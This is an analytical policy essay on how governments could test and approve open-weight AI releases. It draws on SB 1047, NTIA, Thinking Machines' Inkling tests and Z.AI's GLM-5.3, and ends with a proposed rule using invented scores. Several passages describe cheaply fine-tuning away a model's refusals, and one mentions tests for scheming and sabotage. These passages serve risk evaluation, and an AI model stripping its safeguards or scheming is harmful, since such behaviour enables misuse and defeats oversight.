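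*SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that the August amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law. Calvin, who wrote the overview, worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill. Someone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model would have no duties, while someone who spent more could become responsible as a developer. The original developer would be liable only if its model had materially helped the misuser. It would not be liable if the misuser could have built an equally dangerous model from scratch just as easily.

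The amendments did not resolve the hardest case, in which someone spends a few dollars to strip the refusals from published weights. The final bill still forbade a developer to release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would enable critical harm. Read literally, the bill's definition of a derivative included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which would exclude the cheap retraining that removes refusals. The drafters probably did not intend this, since they separately required developers to test for the removal of safeguards by any means.

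Brookings defended the bill by arguing that developers already owed reasonable care under ordinary law. An open-weight developer could have shown such care by filtering its training data and testing modified versions of its model, so the bill was not necessarily a veto. But the bill set no score at which a risk became unreasonable, so a developer might not have learned the limit until the attorney general sued.

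SB 1047 would also not have covered most of the open models that caused the dispute of 2026. By ChinaTalk's count, even the largest Chinese training run reached only a fifth of the bill's computing threshold. A state agency could have lowered the computing threshold from 2027, but not the $100 million cost threshold.

### Duties that match what a developer controls

*Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) describes another approach, from more recent California legislation. The state's Digital Age Assurance Act requires operating system providers to ask for a user's age when an account is set up and pass an age range to apps. Apple and Microsoft can do this, but the volunteers who maintain a version of Linux may not offer user accounts at all. Legislators revised the rules to exclude anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets recipients copy, redistribute and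 modify it.

Copying that exemption into a law on frontier models would let a developer avoid testing by choosing a licence that qualifies. Slater draws the broader lesson that duties should match what each party knows and controls, and does not recommend exempting everything open.

Before publication, an open-weight developer controls the training data, the tests and the release date. Afterwards it can still warn users about faults and stop distributing a bad version. Hosting companies control their own services, so the law can require them to filter requests and ban abusive customers. If a duty covers only the dangers a developer knows about, the developer can avoid it by not looking for them. The law would therefore have to require the tests regardless of what the developer already suspects.

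### Lighter tests for weaker models

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, considered whether the government should restrict open weights. NTIA's *Recommendations* found too little evidence to justify restrictions then, or to rule them out for the future. The agency wanted the government to collect evidence, compare it with stated thresholds, and act if a model's added risks substantially outweighed its added benefits. It also recommended criteria for deciding which models should be tested before their weights became widely available.

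NTIA warned against using size alone to decide which models to exempt. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights beat the older Llama 2 with 70 billion on several tests, and some biological design tools had only hundreds of millions of weights. A short test of dangerous abilities would therefore be a better basis for exemption. Examiners should first remove the model's refusals, which costs little, so that a developer cannot get an exemption by training the model to decline every question.

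Tse and colleagues would base the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model well below them would need only a simplified evaluation. One that matched them would go through standard tests, and one that exceeded them would also need an outside audit and close monitoring after release.

*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) applies a similar principle to the choice of test. If two evaluations are equally effective, a regulator should require the less burdensome one. Researchers first have to establish which evaluations are equally effective, so the paper recommends that they record each new test's burden as well as its results.

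### Deadlines, reasons and appeals

A deadline prevents examiners from blocking a model by never finishing their review. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer could release its model as soon as the deadline passed. That always leaves an open-weight developer a way to publish, but it could also allow the release of a dangerous, untested model if an underfunded office missed the deadline.

A safer rule would allow release after the examiners miss their deadline only if the model had passed the same test run by an accredited outside team. The time limit should start when the developer hands over the weights, so that the developer cannot use up the examiners' time by withholding them. A limit that is too short would weaken the test by leaving examiners no time to try stronger attacks.

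The developer should receive written reasons for any refusal, including which danger the examiners found, how the model scored, and how far the score would have to fall to pass. Examiners could show the details of their attack only to the developer's cleared staff and a judge.

Any appeal also has to be quick. Open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so a developer that won its case after two years might have a model nobody wanted. Both the Senate draft and Anthropic's bill give a court some role, but a right to sue is of little use unless the court has a deadline to rule.

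### How Inkling passed a test of added risk

A marginal-risk standard gives an open-weight developer a realistic way to pass the test. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported a high-level consensus that governments should judge openness by its marginal risk.

Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, applied such a standard to its own models in July 2026. It released Inkling's weights on 15 July but held back those of a lighter model, Inkling-Small, until it had finished testing that model, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). It had published both sets of weights by the end of the month.

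Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes the tests. The company's own evaluators measured dangerous knowledge and the ability to use it. Four outside organisations also examined Inkling before release, including FAR.AI, which tested it for hacking and weapons risks, and Apollo Research, which looked for scheming and sabotage. The company then fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests and tested them again. The modified models did about as well as existing open-weight models on hacking and weapons tasks, so the company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

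This is good evidence that an open-weight developer can complete such a test and pass. But Thinking Machines chose its own pass mark, and its post describes the results without giving scores. The post says only that fine-tuning taught the models to comply. OpenAI used a stronger attack on gpt-oss, also training it in biology and hacking. A regulator would need to apply that stronger attack to both the new model and the models it is compared with.

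A marginal standard also needs a cap, or a series of small increases in risk could add up to a large one. SB 1047 limited the problem in another way. A developer was not responsible for harm caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, such as in a textbook, but other models covered by the bill did not count as sources.

### Credit for safeguards that last

A worst-case test already accounts for durable safeguards. If filtering the training data kept dangerous facts out of the weights, and the examiners cannot restore them within their budget, the model they modified gets a lower risk score. Deducting extra points for the filter would count the same protection twice.

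A model whose training data was filtered can still use dangerous information it finds online, so examiners should give it search tools and relevant documents during the test. Casper and colleagues note that human experts find answers on the web more effectively than novices do, so a model trained without material on a subject may also be worse at searching for it. To their knowledge, nobody had tested this directly in large models. If they are right, filtering could lower a model's score even when it has internet access.

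### From restricted access to published weights

A rule could also include a staged release like the one Z.AI chose for GLM-5.3, in which the weights are published last. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, recommend basing the level of access to a model on the evidence of its safety. Most models could still be open. For scientifically useful models above a safety threshold, they suggest letting only verified researchers download the weights, much as the UK Biobank controls access to medical data. Other researchers could use the model in a secure environment without receiving the weights.

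Restricted access preserves some benefits of openness, but not the freedom to share a modified model. It also depends on every approved researcher keeping the weights secret. Özcan and colleagues point out that licence terms provide little protection once weights are public, citing allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban.

Casper and colleagues discuss technical ways to give partial access to a model. A developer could keep some layers on its own servers while users run the rest, but attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers, and sending data back and forth slows the model down. The developer could instead encrypt the model so that it runs only on inputs the developer has processed, but existing methods work only for models with tens of millions of weights, which rules out frontier models.

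Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 shows that the final stage can come quickly. The company introduced the model on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights because the model's hacking ability had grown faster than expected. It published them on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Z.AI had added two weeks of safety evaluation, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). The model's licence also requires companies with annual revenue above $10 billion to pass a security review before offering it to outside customers.

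A staged path becomes a veto if a model never reaches the last stage. Thinking Machines says its stages do not automatically end with published weights, and it has not yet decided what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next. A company can leave that undecided for its own releases, but a law should state in advance what the developer must show at each stage and when the examiners must decide.

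### Time for defenders to prepare

Delaying a release can reduce the harm a model might do, even if the model does not change. Thinking Machines recommends giving trusted defenders early access so they can find and repair weaknesses, as Anthropic did with Mythos. A model too dangerous to publish in January might be acceptable in July, once software companies have fixed the flaws it can exploit.

NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a new ability appearing in closed models and reaching open ones. It wanted the government to measure this period because restrictions work best before an open model has the ability. The period is getting shorter for hacking. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the best open Chinese models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down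 from 6 to 10 months in 2025.

Two weeks is probably too short for defenders. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that Z.AI and Chinese security teams had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. When the company announced GLM-5.3, only 53 of the vulnerabilities, about 2 percent, were public. The rest were still secret while Z.AI notified the projects. Some may have been fixed, but users had probably not installed thousands of fixes by the time the weights appeared.

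A longer delay would help more with hacking risks than with biological ones. The law should also set an end date for the delay, because if officials could extend it until defenders felt ready, they could keep a model closed indefinitely.

### Publicly funded tests

The cost of a worst-case test might lead a university or a small start-up to abandon an open release. Public funding would remove that obstacle, but CAISI would need a much larger budget. NTIA warned in 2024 that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks from AI models.

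### Antitrust protection in exchange for open releases

A proposal the Manhattan Institute published in October 2026 would give companies a reason to seek approval for open releases. Leading American developers want protection from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against security threats and distillation. In return, the proposal would require them to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after the models pass independent risk evaluations.

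The institute wants these releases to compete with Chinese models, which made up 41 percent of Hugging Face downloads in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5 percent for American ones. It says the American models would have to be strong enough to compete, safe enough to publish, and no threat to their developers' intellectual property. It believes some models can meet all three conditions but admits the range may be narrow.

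The evaluation would still need a pass mark that open models could meet. A company that wants antitrust protection but would prefer to keep its models closed has little reason to make them pass. It could submit a model that fails, blame the evaluators and publish nothing. The government could prevent this by ending the protection unless the company published an approved model, even a less capable one, within a fixed period.

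### One combined rule

Lawmakers could combine most of these devices in a rule like the one below. Its scores measure dangerous ability from 0 to 100, and all the figures are invented.

1. Before releasing a general-purpose model, any developer that has spent over $10 million on it runs a short screening test on a copy without refusals. The cost of any larger model it distilled counts towards the total.
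2. Each January, a public testing office sets a baseline for hacking and another for biological weapons. Each is the score of the best model that anyone can download, from any country, after modification. A model at least 20 points below both baselines needs no further testing.
3. The office pays for the full test. It modifies an open model using $1 million of computing, search tools and specialist documents, and attacks a closed model through its service. A release passes if neither score is more than 10 points above the baseline or higher than 90.
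4. If an open model exceeds the 10-point margin in hacking but scores no higher than 90, the developer gives defenders early access and may publish after six months. It may publish sooner if a comparable foreign model becomes available for download. In biology, the developer has to lower the score.
5. The office decides within 45 days of receiving the weights and may take 30 more if it explains why. If it misses the deadline, the developer may publish once an accredited outside team has run the same test and found that the model passes.
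6. A refusal states the danger, the score and the reduction needed. A judge rules on any appeal within 30 days.
7. After publication, the developer warns users about faults and stops distributing any version the office recalls. It has no duty to control other people's copies.

A separate test for loss of control would use the same pass mark for open and closed releases, because there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases that risk.

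### Three models under the rule

Suppose both baselines are 72. A university has a model well behind the frontier, a start-up has one that roughly matches the best open model, and a large company has one far above it. The table shows their scores after modification, along with those of the large company's next model.

| Developer | Hacking | Biology | Result for an open release |
|---|---|---|---|
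| University | 45 | 50 | Exempt after screening |
| Start-up | 74 | 71 | Passes |
| Large company | 88 | 94 | Refused |
| Large company's next model | 88 | 80 | May publish after six months |

The university's model is more than 20 points below both baselines, so the university can publish as soon as it has run the screening test. The start-up's model needs the full test but is only 2 points above the baseline in hacking and 1 point below it in biology. If the office meets its deadline, the test delays the start-up by at most 75 days, and the start-up pays nothing for the examiners' work.

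The large company cannot publish the weights of its first model because the biology score is above 90. It can still sell access if the safeguards on its closed service keep both scores at 45. Unlearning is not a reliable quick fix for the weights, because further training can reverse it. But the company knows what score its next model needs, so it filters the relevant biology out of that model's training data.

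That next model scores 80 in biology, 8 points above the baseline, and passes. Its hacking score is 16 points above the baseline but below 90. If the company submits the model on 1 January and the office decides on 15 February, the company can publish the weights on 15 August. Until then, it can sell access to the model and let defenders use it to find flaws.

### The best objections from each side

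Supporters of open weights can object that the rule still vetoes the best models. The large company could sell its first model but could not publish it, whatever changes it made to the finished weights. As models improve, more of them will reach the cap. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any safe form of open release, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

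The objection is correct for models above the cap. A defender of the rule can reply that each refusal covers one model for a stated danger, and that the developer knows the pass mark before it starts training. This reply is stronger for biology than for hacking, because hacking skill is hard to separate from ordinary programming skill. To let stronger programming models through, the government would have to raise the hacking cap as software defences improve.

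People who worry about misuse can object that the examiners may miss a better attack, and that nobody can recall the weights after release. GLM-5.3 is a strong example. Z.AI built it by giving GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public, much more training without changing the base model. By the company's own figures, the score on ExploitBench, which tests Chrome exploits, rose from 24.4 to 54.4 percent. An examiner who had modified GLM-5.2 on a small budget could have greatly underestimated what its weights made possible.

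One reply is that most misusers lack the training systems and staff needed for such an improvement. But a foreign government could have them, and so could a company that publishes its improved version. The rule could lower the cap from 90 to 60 to leave room for a similar 30-point jump. But the best downloadable model already scores 72, so a cap of 60 would block new models that score between 60 and 72, even though people can already download a stronger one.
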